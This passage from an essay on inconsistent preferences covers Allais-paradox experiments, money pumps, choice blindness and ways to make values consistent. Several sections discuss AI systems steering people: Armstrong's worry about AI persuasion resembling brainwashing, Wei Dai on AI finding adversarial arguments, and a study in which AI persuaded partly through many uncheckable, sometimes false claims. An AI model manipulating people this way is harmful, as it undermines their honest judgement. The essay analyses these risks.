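| First pair, riskier | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second pair, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second pair, riskier | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose the safer gamble in the first pair and the riskier one in the second. But the two pairs differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each pair those tickets pay the same whichever gamble the person picks. The statistician Leonard Savage held that a result should not affect a choice if it is the same either way. He made the popular choices himself when Allais tested him in 1952, then changed them and said he had corrected an error. Allais thought the popular choices were reasonable, because only the first pair offers a certain million.

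In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky had 29 people make choices that tested the axiom, gave them an argument for the position they had rejected, and let them choose again. The most common pattern was still to violate the axiom. The sample was small and the money was imaginary, but Herweg, Hippel and colleagues report in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) that Humphrey and Kruse have since confirmed the result by modern standards.

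Humphrey and Kruse's 2024 experiment had 147 participants, who knew that one of their choices would decide their pay. At first 60 of them broke the rule, in both directions about equally, as one might expect from noise. These 60 then read Savage's argument, and 32 switched to obeying the rule. The other 87 read Allais's argument, and 33 switched to breaking it. After this reflection the number of violations had barely changed, from 60 to 61, but the violations were more systematic, with 50 of the 61 following Allais's pattern. Each person read only the case against what they had just done, so part of the effect may be a willingness to go along with whichever argument they had just read.

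A person can rank all four of Allais's gambles from best to worst, keep that ranking for life, and still break Savage's rule, so breaking the rule doesn't require a preference cycle. People who reject Savage's argument may therefore be rejecting an additional requirement about risk, and we can't tell from this whether they would also defend a cycle.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, whether they wanted each of six rules to make choices for them. Under one of these rules, transitivity, anyone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. Participants accepted the rules about 85 per cent of the time. To check that people were not just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, which participants accepted about 10 per cent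 of the time.

Participants then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to provoke violations. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Finally, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing. The percentages below omit a few cases in which people did something else.

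| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when a pair comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Do not let a third option change the choice between two | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence (close to Savage's rule) | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take a lottery with better chances at every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
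| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Breaches of the rule about repeated pairs directly measure noise. Of the participants who accepted that rule, 46 per cent broke it at least once in a session of about an hour. Of those who accepted transitivity, 43 per cent broke it. Since so many people answered the same question differently within the hour, some apparent cycles must be noise too. But when participants saw a cycle in their choices, they usually removed it and rarely gave up transitivity. This is the best experimental support for the view that people can reach consistent preferences by steps they endorse.

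The conflicts that participants left alone are harder to interpret, because some people may have been content with them while others were probably tired. In a version where making one's own choice instead of accepting a rule cost $1, people left 33 per cent of conflicts alone at the first opportunity to revise and 65 per cent at the last. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment on the independence rule with 500 people, with less encouraging results. Participants changed their lotteries to fit the rule in 31 per cent of conflicts, and changed them to fit the opposite rule just as often. Those who did well on a test of careful thinking were about as likely to drop the independence rule as to obey it, while those who did badly preferred to obey it. If reflection led people to this rule, one would expect the careful thinkers to favour it more.

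### Replications and a rival result

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time, weighting each person equally and allowing for the same person's answers being related. People were reliably more willing to change their choices to fit a rule than to fit its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and the rule about third options. For the other four, the difference could have been due to chance. The comparison for one of these, the rule about repeated pairs, had little data because hardly anyone had accepted the opposite of that rule.

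In March 2025, researchers tested the rule about third options on 451 Americans online. People who had accepted the rule and then broken it corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, against 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The effect is real but much smaller than in the original laboratory study, where the figure by the same measure was 71 per cent. Of the online participants, 78 per cent accepted the rule and 51 per cent accepted its opposite, so at least 29 per cent must have accepted both. Someone who accepts two rules that always disagree has probably not understood at least one of them, so it is risky to treat an online participant's acceptance of a rule as a considered judgement.

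Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple rules but may not recognise violations of complicated ones, even when an experimenter points them out. Many of the conflicts people leave uncorrected would then be errors they cannot see. In experiments on choice blindness, people even fail to notice when someone has swapped the option they chose for another. But Bayle and colleagues also interpret the persistent violations of independence as a rejection of the rule, and we cannot tell which interpretation is right by counting revisions.

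Herweg and colleagues found much more settled conflict. They thought that putting sensible rules next to absurd ones had made the sensible ones look too attractive, and that people needed to see why they might want to break them. One such reason is regret. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be red, blue or green, and there are three gambles.

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 10 |
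| B | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Someone who most wants to avoid large regrets will take B over A, because a green ball would leave her 20 worse off with A than with B, while B can never leave her more than 10 worse off than A. For the same reason she will take C over B and A over C. Her preferences form a cycle, yet she can give a sensible reason for each of them. One could call her consistent by treating "10 when I might have had 30" as a different outcome from a plain 10, but if any feeling about a choice can count as part of the outcome, almost no pattern of choices will count as inconsistent.

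Herweg and colleagues tested 237 people in Bonn in November 2022 on transitivity and three other rules, using gambles in which regret could affect choices. Everyone could revise every choice, including people who had never accepted a rule. The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person later corrected it and wanted the rule, and intentional if the person kept it and did not want the rule. About a quarter of the 948 combinations of person and rule fitted one of these descriptions, and 70 per cent of those were intentional. Intentional violations also clearly outnumbered mistakes for transitivity alone.

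The two laboratory results are less contradictory than they look. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied people who had already accepted a rule, using lotteries that often gave them no reason to break it. Herweg and colleagues included people whether or not they had accepted the rule, and gave them a reason to break it. Their method may still overcount settled conflict, because people often dislike having choices made for them. Someone might decline the transitivity rule because she wants to choose for herself, leave her choices alone because revising them is tedious, and be counted in the intentional group without having justified a cycle to herself. Even so, it is no longer safe to assume that people who see a cycle in their preferences will want to remove it. Many do when the cycle is pointless, but some keep a cycle that serves a purpose they care about.

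### From small gambles to serious values

None of these percentages measures how much contradiction a human mind contains. Nielsen and Rehbeck picked lotteries that were likely to produce violations, with prizes of at most $30, and their participants earned about $14 on average. People who correct a choice between two such lotteries give up almost nothing. Ana would have to give up a life she has a strong motive to choose, so the experiments may make consistency look easier than it is. They may also make people look more careless than they are, because most people wouldn't spend long resolving a conflict worth a few dollars but might spend years on one about their work or family.

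Serious values are also harder to test. Tversky could ask about the same pair of gambles 20 times because the choices were small and repeatable, but people can't repeat a decision like whether to have children in that way. Without repetition, an experimenter cannot easily separate random variation from a lasting conflict. The preferences in these experiments are also very different from the memories and moral traits that people mention in studies of what makes someone the same person. A student who changes her mind about a $10 lottery shows that she can willingly give up one inconsistent preference, but that preference had very little to do with who she is.

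## How an inconsistency can be used to steer someone

The experimenters who found conflicts in people's choices pointed them out and let people revise, but a trader could keep quiet about the same conflicts and make money from them. Philosophers call this a money pump and have used it to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. It is also the clearest case of a contradiction that gives an outsider power over someone.

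### The money pump

Ana starts with the useful life, and a trader repeatedly offers her a different life in exchange for her current one and a fee of 0.5 units. She accepts each offer because the new life is worth more to her than the fee.

| Swap | Worth to Ana | Fee | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful to adventurous | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adventurous to quiet | 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Quiet to useful | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

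She is back where she began and 1.5 units poorer. If her preferences stay the same, the trader can repeat the swaps, and ten laps will cost her 15 units. A trader who charged almost as much as each swap is worth to her could take nearly 6 units a lap, because her preferences around the loop add up to 6 instead of 0.

This cannot happen to someone with a utility function, because the values she places on the swaps add up to 0 over any series that returns her to where she started. She pays a fee only if it is less than the swap is worth to her, so the fees for the whole series would total less than 0, which means the trader would have to pay her.

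The pump works only under rather special conditions. Ana's preferences have to stay the same, even after the third swap has put her back where she started. She has to judge each offer by itself, without considering what comes next. The trader also has to control the offers, because otherwise a rival could undercut him until Ana was paying almost nothing for each swap. Changing lives also takes time, and a year of adventure would probably change what she thought of the other two lives.

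Unstable preferences don't always protect her, though. Suppose she again follows one of her three motives each day, picked at random. If the trader makes one offer a day, she has a two-thirds chance of accepting it, and a lap takes four and a half days on average. The trader is now profiting from her changes of mind, and he doesn't need a cycle to do that. This is less clearly exploitation, since people willingly pay to change a hotel booking.

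### Looking ahead and sticking to a plan

Ana can defend herself by thinking ahead. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the trader will leave as soon as she refuses one. If she accepted the second offer, she would have the quiet life and would then pay to swap it for the useful one. She would be back where she started, 1.5 units poorer. She would rather keep the adventurous life, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. She has then paid 0.5 units for a life she prefers to the one she had.

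A cleverer trader can turn her foresight against her. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets a stricter test, in which people pay for something they could have kept for free even though they knew in advance what decisions they would face. Ana fails it. Suppose she starts with the quiet life, and the trader announces three offers:

1. She can pay 0.5 to make him leave, and keep the quiet life.
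2. If she refuses, she can have the adventurous life instead, at no charge, and he will leave.
3. If she refuses again, she can have the useful life instead, at no charge.

At the third offer she would take the useful life, which she prefers to the quiet one. The second offer is therefore a choice between adventure and the useful life, and she would take adventure. The first offer is then a choice between adventure and the quiet life less 0.5, so she pays the 0.5 to keep the quiet life. She could have kept it for nothing by refusing all three offers.

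Edward McClennen, another philosopher, argued that a rational person can settle on a plan and carry it out even if she would prefer to depart from it when the time comes. Ana could decide at the start to refuse every offer. Critics ask why she would stick to the plan at the third offer, when she wants the useful life more than the one she has. Although resolve can stop her wasting money, it doesn't help her choose a plan. She can rule out paying 0.5 for what she already has, but she thinks each of the three lives is worse than one of the others.

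### Options that a person cannot rank

Money pumps are also supposed to work on people with incomplete preferences. For example, a musician might have three possible jobs. A is a teaching post, A+ is the same post with slightly better pay, and B is a place in an orchestra. She prefers A+ to A but cannot rank B against either. If she holds A+, she may be willing to swap it for B, and then B for A, since each time she doesn't think the new job is worse than the one she gives up. She would end up with A, although she could have kept A+.

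Elliott Thornley's reply, *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), examined theorems that writers on AI had often cited as showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing a strategy certain to turn out worse than another it could have followed. He concluded that none of them shows this. (Expected utility is the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.) The musician, for example, can adopt the rule of never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She may still swap A+ for B, but she will then refuse A, because it is worse than the A+ she gave up. She ends with B, which she doesn't regard as worse than A+.

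The rule has to account for future offers as well as past choices. John Wentworth, who also writes about AI, proposed swapping only for something one definitely prefers. This protects the musician in the first sequence, because she never gives up A+. But suppose she starts with A, and someone will offer her A+ only if she first accepts B. Under Wentworth's rule, she refuses B and misses A+. To avoid this, she has to compare the outcomes of whole plans and discard any plan whose outcome is worse than another's.

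Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the arguments Thornley was attacking, asked him for a concrete example of behaviour that is incoherent but not exploitable. *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* says Thornley struggled to give one, and offers a scientist who searches for alien life with no idea whether the result will be a Nobel prize or an invasion. This isn't a good example, because she could value the search itself enough to prefer it to her other options whatever it leads to, and being unable to predict a result is different from having inconsistent preferences about it. The musician is a better example because her behaviour depends on her past. She would refuse A after giving up A+ but might accept it otherwise, and no fixed set of scores for the three jobs would produce that.

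Thornley's argument shows that having no settled ranking is not enough to make someone exploitable. Ana's preferences are complete and cyclic, so the argument does not show that she is safe from exploitation.

### From money to values

An outsider can also use Ana's cycle to change what she wants, without taking any money. Suppose an adviser correctly tells her that her three comparisons are inconsistent and offers to go through them with her one at a time. She accepts the first two, sees the ranking they imply, and drops the third because it doesn't fit.

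| Comparison left until last | Ranking she reaches |
|---|---|
| Useful or quiet | Quiet, adventurous, useful |
| Quiet or adventurous | Adventurous, useful, quiet |
| Adventurous or useful | Useful, quiet, adventurous |

The adviser can put any of the three lives at the top of Ana's ranking by choosing which comparison to leave until last. He never has to lie, and at every step Ana thinks she is becoming more consistent. He can steer her because of how she settles conflicts. If she always gave up her weakest preference, for the useful life over the quiet one, she would end with the quiet life at the top whatever order he chose.

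A teacher can have the same effect. A student who finds two moral philosophers equally persuasive may adopt the views of whichever she reads first, and then see the other as making interesting mistakes. One remedy is to show her which views she would have adopted in each order and ask her to judge again. This works only if she has a further preference about how to settle such conflicts. Many people seem not to have one, and when they can't ignore a tension in their values, they go by their feelings and their friends.

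Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, compares this weakness to adversarial examples in machine learning. These are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained system gets them badly wrong. An image classifier might label a picture of a panda correctly, then call an almost identical picture a gibbon. Wei Dai suspects that human values work sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and lead to a lot of bad behaviour outside it. An extremely persuasive but wrong argument would be the counterpart of the altered picture.

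The comparison is imperfect because the picture still shows a panda whatever the classifier says, but there may be nothing outside a person's values that could make them wrong. Wei Dai answers that if people's judgements become more or less random in very unfamiliar situations, it would be odd to treat the random part as what they really value. Other researchers doubt that people are so fragile, because explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one in which humans evolved. The comparison also supports only part of the claim about contradictions. A classifier that gives two labels to effectively the same picture resembles the diner who orders fish or stew depending on the order of the menu. But a person who is misled by a clever argument about something unfamiliar may be ignorant of it rather than inconsistent.

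The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a test for whether a method of persuasion is safe. If an AI system could use the method to convince anyone of anything, the method does not constrain the system and probably doesn't track the truth. Suppose a speaker can convince 95 per cent of listeners of a claim whether it is true or false. Learning that a listener now believes the claim shows what the speaker wanted, but it should not change the odds that the claim is true, since they are multiplied by 0.95/0.95, which is 1.

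Armstrong worried that an AI system might change people as thoroughly as brainwashing does while using only methods that seem harmless, such as a quiet conversation. One reply is that universities also change their students' values, but a university can't make its students believe whatever it likes. Armstrong treated the power to make people believe anything as enough to show that a method is unsafe, but added that a method without that power can be unsafe too. A speaker who could convince people of most falsehoods, but not all, would pass his test and still be dangerous.

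### Choice blindness

Experiments on choice blindness come close to secretly changing someone's preferences. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they reported noticing only afterwards, the figure was at most 26 per cent. Some people justified their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had.

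Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When people turned back to the first page, a hidden strip of paper had come away and two statements now said the opposite, with the same ratings beside them. The experimenter asked them to read out and explain these answers. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who had given a rating of 1 or 9 still missed the reversal about a third of the time. Those who said they had strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice the reversals than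 the rest.

People who defend an answer they didn't give may still have settled views. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) suggests that many of them notice the change and say nothing. The researchers had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, which eight times showed them the photograph they hadn't chosen. People mentioned 56 per cent of these swaps during the experiment, but when the researchers later told them about the swaps, they correctly identified 84 per cent. Ten people had never mentioned a swap. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for photographs they hadn't chosen. People's pupils also widened at swaps they didn't mention, as they do when someone is surprised.

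With photographs of faces, which are closer to the original experiment, 23 other people missed more swaps, failing to identify 26 per cent of them either at the time or afterwards. Grassi and colleagues used more swaps per person and no sleight of hand, both of which make detection easier, and they did not test moral opinions. Hall and colleagues asked people afterwards whether anything had seemed wrong, and few of those who had kept quiet said yes. Politeness probably explains some choice blindness with photographs, but it is a weaker explanation of the moral reversals.

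Forgetting is another possible explanation, but not a complete one, according to the title of a 2014 article, *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. We also know little about how long the effect lasts. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in some experiments liked the option they had rejected more a few seconds after being given it. In the moral survey, the researchers explained the trick straight afterwards, so nobody found out whether the new opinions would have lasted.

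None of this shows that the influence worked through inconsistency. The trick gives people false evidence about themselves. Even a perfectly consistent person with an ordinary memory would trust a form she had just filled in, and might reasonably conclude that she had misread the question or forgotten her reason for the answer. Trust alone does not easily explain how fluently people argued for the other side. They must have had reasons for both views available, much as Ana has motives for each of her three lives, but a person can know good arguments on both sides without contradicting herself.

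### Persuasion by AI systems

The best evidence on deliberate persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), a preprint that first appeared in June 2026. Its four experiments covered 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. People chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which, while a control group chatted with an AI system about something neutral. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with positions on British policy, ten in all, from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the first two, the AI systems moved people about 14 points further than the neutral conversation did.

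The human persuaders included championship debaters, who could prepare and win cash prizes. In the second experiment, some of them had coaching, including practice against the AI system that had beaten them. The researchers also slowed some of the AI systems and shortened their messages to match the debaters'.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
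|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

When limited to human speed and length, the AI systems did no better than the coached debaters. They also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, with the average falling from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 kinds of persuader, human and AI, the number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far people moved. The number of accurate claims alone predicted the results less well. People could barely tell when a persuader was making things up, and false claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as true ones. This is a mild version of what Armstrong feared, though a shift of 14 points is very far from being able to convince anyone of anything.

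In the fourth experiment, people received a real £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to an AI system gave about 21 pence more.

Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, a new request for a donation showed no detectable effect from either the AI systems or the human persuaders. But these were single conversations between strangers, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would have a lasting effect.

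These results point more to ignorance and trust than to inconsistency. If people change their views because they hear many claims they can't check, a consistent listener who trusted the speaker would do the same. Conflicting values may have contributed, but testing that would take a different experiment. A researcher would first have to measure how much each person's views on a topic conflicted, perhaps by asking the same questions in several orders, and then see whether people with more conflict changed their views more than equally informed and trusting people with less.

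### Steering people who are consistent

A person without contradictions would still be easy to steer in several ways. Suppose Ana, now fully consistent, thinks there is an even chance that a village school is good. Ten inspectors have written reports. A favourable report is twice as likely if the school is good, and an unfavourable one is twice as likely if it is bad. Five reports are favourable and five are unfavourable, so reading all ten would leave her at 50 per cent. If the headteacher shows her only the five favourable ones, the odds double five times, to 32 to 1, and she becomes 97 per cent confident that the school is good. Every report is genuine and her reasoning is faultless. She goes wrong only because she doesn't know that the headteacher chose which reports she saw.

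Payments and threats also work on consistent people, sometimes better. If Ana prefers the quiet life to teaching by exactly 3 units, someone who offers her a little over 3 can be sure she will teach. A robber who demands her money or her life relies on her having a firm preference between them. Someone whose preferences were unpredictable, even to herself, would be harder to bribe or threaten efficiently.

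Self-endorsement doesn't provide much protection either. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) discusses the programs that choose what people see online, which can get better at predicting their users by making them more predictable. Ashton and Franklin think such a program should respect what people want their own preferences to be, because some changes are welcome. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms and would be glad to start liking them. But they admit that a program could get round this by first changing what people want their preferences to be. A user might then approve of every new taste and have no conflict to notice. They also hold that people can know about a manipulation and understand how it works, and still fall for it.

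Consistency does protect Ana from money pumps. That is worth having, but most of the swindlers she might meet would be lying to her.

### Conflict as protection

Inner conflict can also make someone harder to steer. Suppose Ana keeps her three motives, with the same rankings as before, but stops deciding by majority and pays for a swap only if all three favour it. Duty rules out exchanging the useful life for the adventurous one, curiosity rules out exchanging the adventurous life for the quiet one, and comfort rules out exchanging the quiet life for the useful one, so the trader can't sell her anything. Her motives conflict as much as they did when he was taking 1.5 units a lap, but her preferences are now incomplete instead of cyclic, so the conflict alone can't have made her exploitable. However, she will also turn down many changes that would do her good overall, because one motive is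 enough to block them.

Contradictory beliefs can protect people as well. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn has learned from everyone around him that helping a slave to escape is wicked. He believes it and decides to turn in his friend Jim, but finds he can't. A more consistent boy might have brought his feelings into line with what he had been taught. Similarly, recruits to a cult may leave because an old belief they never reconciled with the leader's teaching keeps bothering them.

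Wei Dai accepts that people have a safeguard of this sort, since quick feelings and slow reasoning can check each other and leave a person confused when they disagree. He expects it to work against other people much of the time, but to fail against an AI system that searches hard for a way past both. In machine learning, an adversarial example that fools one network often fools others as well, so having several networks vote usually doesn't help much. Ana's motives would protect her only to the extent that different things fool them. Feeling and reasoning can easily go wrong together, as when she badly wants a conclusion to be true.

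### Showing someone a proof of what they will do

*Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* argues that being able to predict everything a person does isn't enough to steer her. Suppose a vastly intelligent machine shows Ana a proof that she will drink tea. She can drink coffee instead. If she would do that, the proof was mistaken, and a machine that makes no mistakes could never have shown it to her. The proof would be the reason for her action only if she were the kind of person who does whatever a machine proves she will do.

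If Ana always does the opposite of what she is told she will do, no prediction shown to her can be right, because a prediction of tea leads to coffee and a prediction of coffee leads to tea. But the machine doesn't have to show her its prediction. With an accurate model of how her choice depends on what she sees and hears, it can search for an input that will lead her to drink tea, such as telling her that she will drink coffee. Readers of the essay made this objection in several forms. One compared steering her to boiling a kettle, which doesn't require controlling each molecule of water.

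The essay's author replied that if outside pressure is strong enough to override Ana, she is no longer there to make the decision, so what happens is not her choice. This makes the claim true largely by definition, and it would be little comfort to her. The reply also needs an account of which influences leave a person intact, since friends and books change people too. Neither side's argument depends on whether Ana is consistent. Somebody who always defies predictions may have consistent preferences and rank defiance highest, and anyone who knows this can get her to drink tea by predicting that she won't.

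## How conflicting preferences can be made consistent, and what is lost

Ana's adviser could lead her to any of three rankings because she had no settled method for making her preferences consistent. She could choose a method in advance, and philosophers and mathematicians have proposed several. But every method makes her give up something she wants, so she first needs a reason to make her preferences consistent at all.

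### Whether an inconsistent person has a reason to change

The usual reason for making preferences consistent is that inconsistency is wasteful. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) reconstructs an argument that people do best, whatever they care about, if they give those things consistent numerical values. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a company that goes through three chief executives with different views. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it cuts everything outside its main business. The company wastes a lot of effort even if none of the three is trying to thwart the others.

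Ana wasted money in a similar way. After three swaps with the trader, she had the same life as before and 1.5 units less. But this is a pure loss only if she ranks the lives consistently, which she doesn't. She valued the swaps at 6 units in total and paid 1.5 for them, so she is 4.5 units better off if she adds up the steps, though 1.5 worse off if she compares the start with the end. It isn't obvious why she should change her preferences because of the loss and ignore the gain.

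The same objection extends much further. Suppose someone values an apple at both $1 and $2. She thinks it fair to swap $2 for an apple, and the apple for $1, so she implicitly treats $2 as no better than $1. By repeating the swaps, she could justify valuing anything at any price. She could then justify becoming less consistent as easily as becoming more consistent. In practice people don't follow such chains of reasoning, just as people with two contradictory beliefs don't use them to infer every other claim.

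Ana has some reason to trust the direct comparison more. The life at the end of the lap is the same as the life at the start, so it is no better or worse for comfort, curiosity or duty, and the money would help her with all three. However, this doesn't tell her which of her three preferences to change.

The strength of the reason also depends on how much she stands to lose. *Agency and Coherence* points out that lifeless surroundings set traps only by chance, whereas consistent agents will actively exploit inconsistent ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone with circular preferences who estimates her likely losses and isn't troubled by them. She might gain more by practising public speaking or going for a jog than by fixing her preferences. He also argues that becoming consistent involves a loss, because each preference in the circle was something the person really wanted, and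 a dollar saved may not make up for giving it up.

In an online argument about AI, one writer claimed that any inconsistent agent able to influence its own long-term future wants to become consistent. By consistency he mainly meant keeping one's preferences from drifting. His opponent replied that he was a counterexample, because he cared about how outcomes came about, had no single ranking of them all, and thought he might be mistaken about some of his preferences. People also seek out experiences and arguments that are likely to change their preferences. The first writer answered that whatever a person wants amounts to an implicit, consistent statement about what should happen for all time. By "preference" he meant what someone would want after unlimited reflection, whether or not they believe they want it now.

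That answer protects the claim by changing "want" to mean what someone would want after unlimited reflection, which nobody can report. In the ordinary sense of "want", one sincere counterexample refutes the claim. But the opponent's reasons don't justify keeping a preference cycle, because a person can care about means, leave outcomes unranked and stay open to persuasion without having one. The opponent was refusing to complete his preferences and fix them for good, which is a much larger change than removing a cycle.

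Cyclic preferences can also leave a person unable to say which of two gambles is better. Carlsmith describes someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. She can toss a coin for apples or pears, or toss one for oranges or grapes. The first gamble looks better if she compares apples with oranges and pears with grapes. The second looks better if she compares grapes with apples and oranges with pears. If separate coins decide the two gambles, there are four equally likely pairs of results, and each gamble gives her the fruit she prefers in two of them. Carlsmith later said that he had misstated the general principle behind the example, but her preferences about fruit still don't tell her which gamble to choose.

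### Adjusting principles and cases

The oldest method of making conflicting preferences consistent is to seek reflective equilibrium. A person looks for principles that would explain the judgements she is surest of, works out what else those principles imply, and revises both the principles and her judgements until they agree.

Carlsmith uses a familiar example of three claims that are each attractive but cannot all be true. The first is that it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to avoid ruining an expensive suit. The second is that it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. The third is that there is no morally significant difference between the two cases. A person can decide that buying the suit is wrong, decide that letting the nearby child drown is permissible, or look for a difference that she had not thought mattered. She cannot keep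 all three claims by saying that she doesn't mind being inconsistent, because in the end she will either blame the buyer or not.

Preferences between whole populations can produce a cycle. Suppose a welfare level above 0 means a life worth living.

| World | People | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| B | 10 and 990 | 101 and 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
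| C | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

B seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it has the same number of people, a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality. By transitivity, C is better than A. With larger numbers, the same reasoning implies that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than any paradise. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. Someone who accepts both steps but still prefers A to C has cyclic preferences like Ana's, and to remove the cycle she must give up one of the steps or accept the conclusion.

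The blogger Scott Alexander, whose response Carlsmith discusses, said he would keep the happy world and stop following the argument. That is easier to defend if there are no moral facts. A scientist looks for a simple curve through her data because she expects it to be closer to the truth. If nothing makes one moral view true, a simple principle has no such advantage over a list of whatever the person feels about each case. Ana is in this position if she is deciding how to live rather than discovering which life is best. She might still want a principle to guide her in unfamiliar choices, but that is a practical benefit, which she can weigh against what she would have to give up to follow it.

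The procedure also has no independent test of when to stop. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* notes that a person seeking reflective equilibrium stops when her morality is perfectly self-consistent, and warns that mistakes at the start can make her stop in the wrong place. Ana's adviser relied on this, since all three rankings he could lead her to would have passed the test of self-consistency.

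### Replacing several values with a simpler one

*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent can come to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. A child who wants to win games may grow into an adult who wants large achievements. A person with many separate worries about damage to nature may become an environmentalist. The agent has to balance simplicity against keeping its existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with concern for total welfare. It gives answers where the intuitions were vague, but only people who care much more about simplicity than conservatism tend to accept all of its answers.

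Ana could do this by deciding that comfort, curiosity and duty are all ways of spending her time well, and then scoring each life by how well she would spend her time in it. That would remove the cycle. But she may have wanted comfort for its own sake, and she would now have a reason to want it only when it makes her time well spent. A new value can end up overriding the old one it was supposed to include. Ngo gives the example of someone who values honesty for itself, becomes a utilitarian, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

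One reader of the essay asked why anyone would replace their values with a broader one. A person who values three things and notices that a fourth would generate them all can use the fourth as a shortcut and still care about the three. Ngo replied that the old values are often too poorly defined to keep. Before Darwin, people had a rough idea that animals were well fitted to their surroundings, and his theory changed what that idea meant. Similarly, a person whose two rules conflict has no answer when both apply, and a broader value supplies one.

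His reply explains why a person would want to clarify her values, but doesn't show that she has to simplify them. Another reader suggested that moral judgement may develop like skill at chess, with the rules becoming more detailed and gaining exceptions. Someone who values honesty and kindness can learn which should take priority in which situations without finding a value that underlies both. People also seem to systematize selectively. Ngo observes that they systematize morality much more than their taste in food, and a reader added that even systematizing morality may be a habit of educated Westerners. Values can also narrow, as when someone who cared about having a successful career comes to care mainly about one ambition.

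### Bargaining among motives

Soares (2016), in *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, warns against making oneself consistent by suppressing conflicting desires. He recommends treating an inner objection as a sign that something needs investigating, and discussing it as if mediating between people. Sometimes a person has to act before resolving the objection, but she should return to it afterwards. On this view, she has resolved the conflict only when she is wholly comfortable with the decision, even if she could already defend it.

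Bargaining may settle what Ana does without making her preferences consistent. Suppose each motive again scores the three lives 2, 1 and 0, so that a quiet life scores 2 for comfort, 1 for duty and 0 for curiosity. If she divides her time equally between the three lives, and the points add up in proportion, each motive gets 1. Bargaining may lead to this as a fair compromise, because no motive is left with 0. But her preferences are still circular when she has to choose between two whole lives, such as the quiet one and the adventurous one.

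The method also requires motives that can bargain with each other. Carlsmith points out that a preference for A over B may be only a disposition to choose A when those are the options. It may not specify how much of A would make up for losing something else, so treating it as a small agent with its own utility function may assume structure it doesn't have. He also worries that a person who leaves the decision to her parts is avoiding making it herself.

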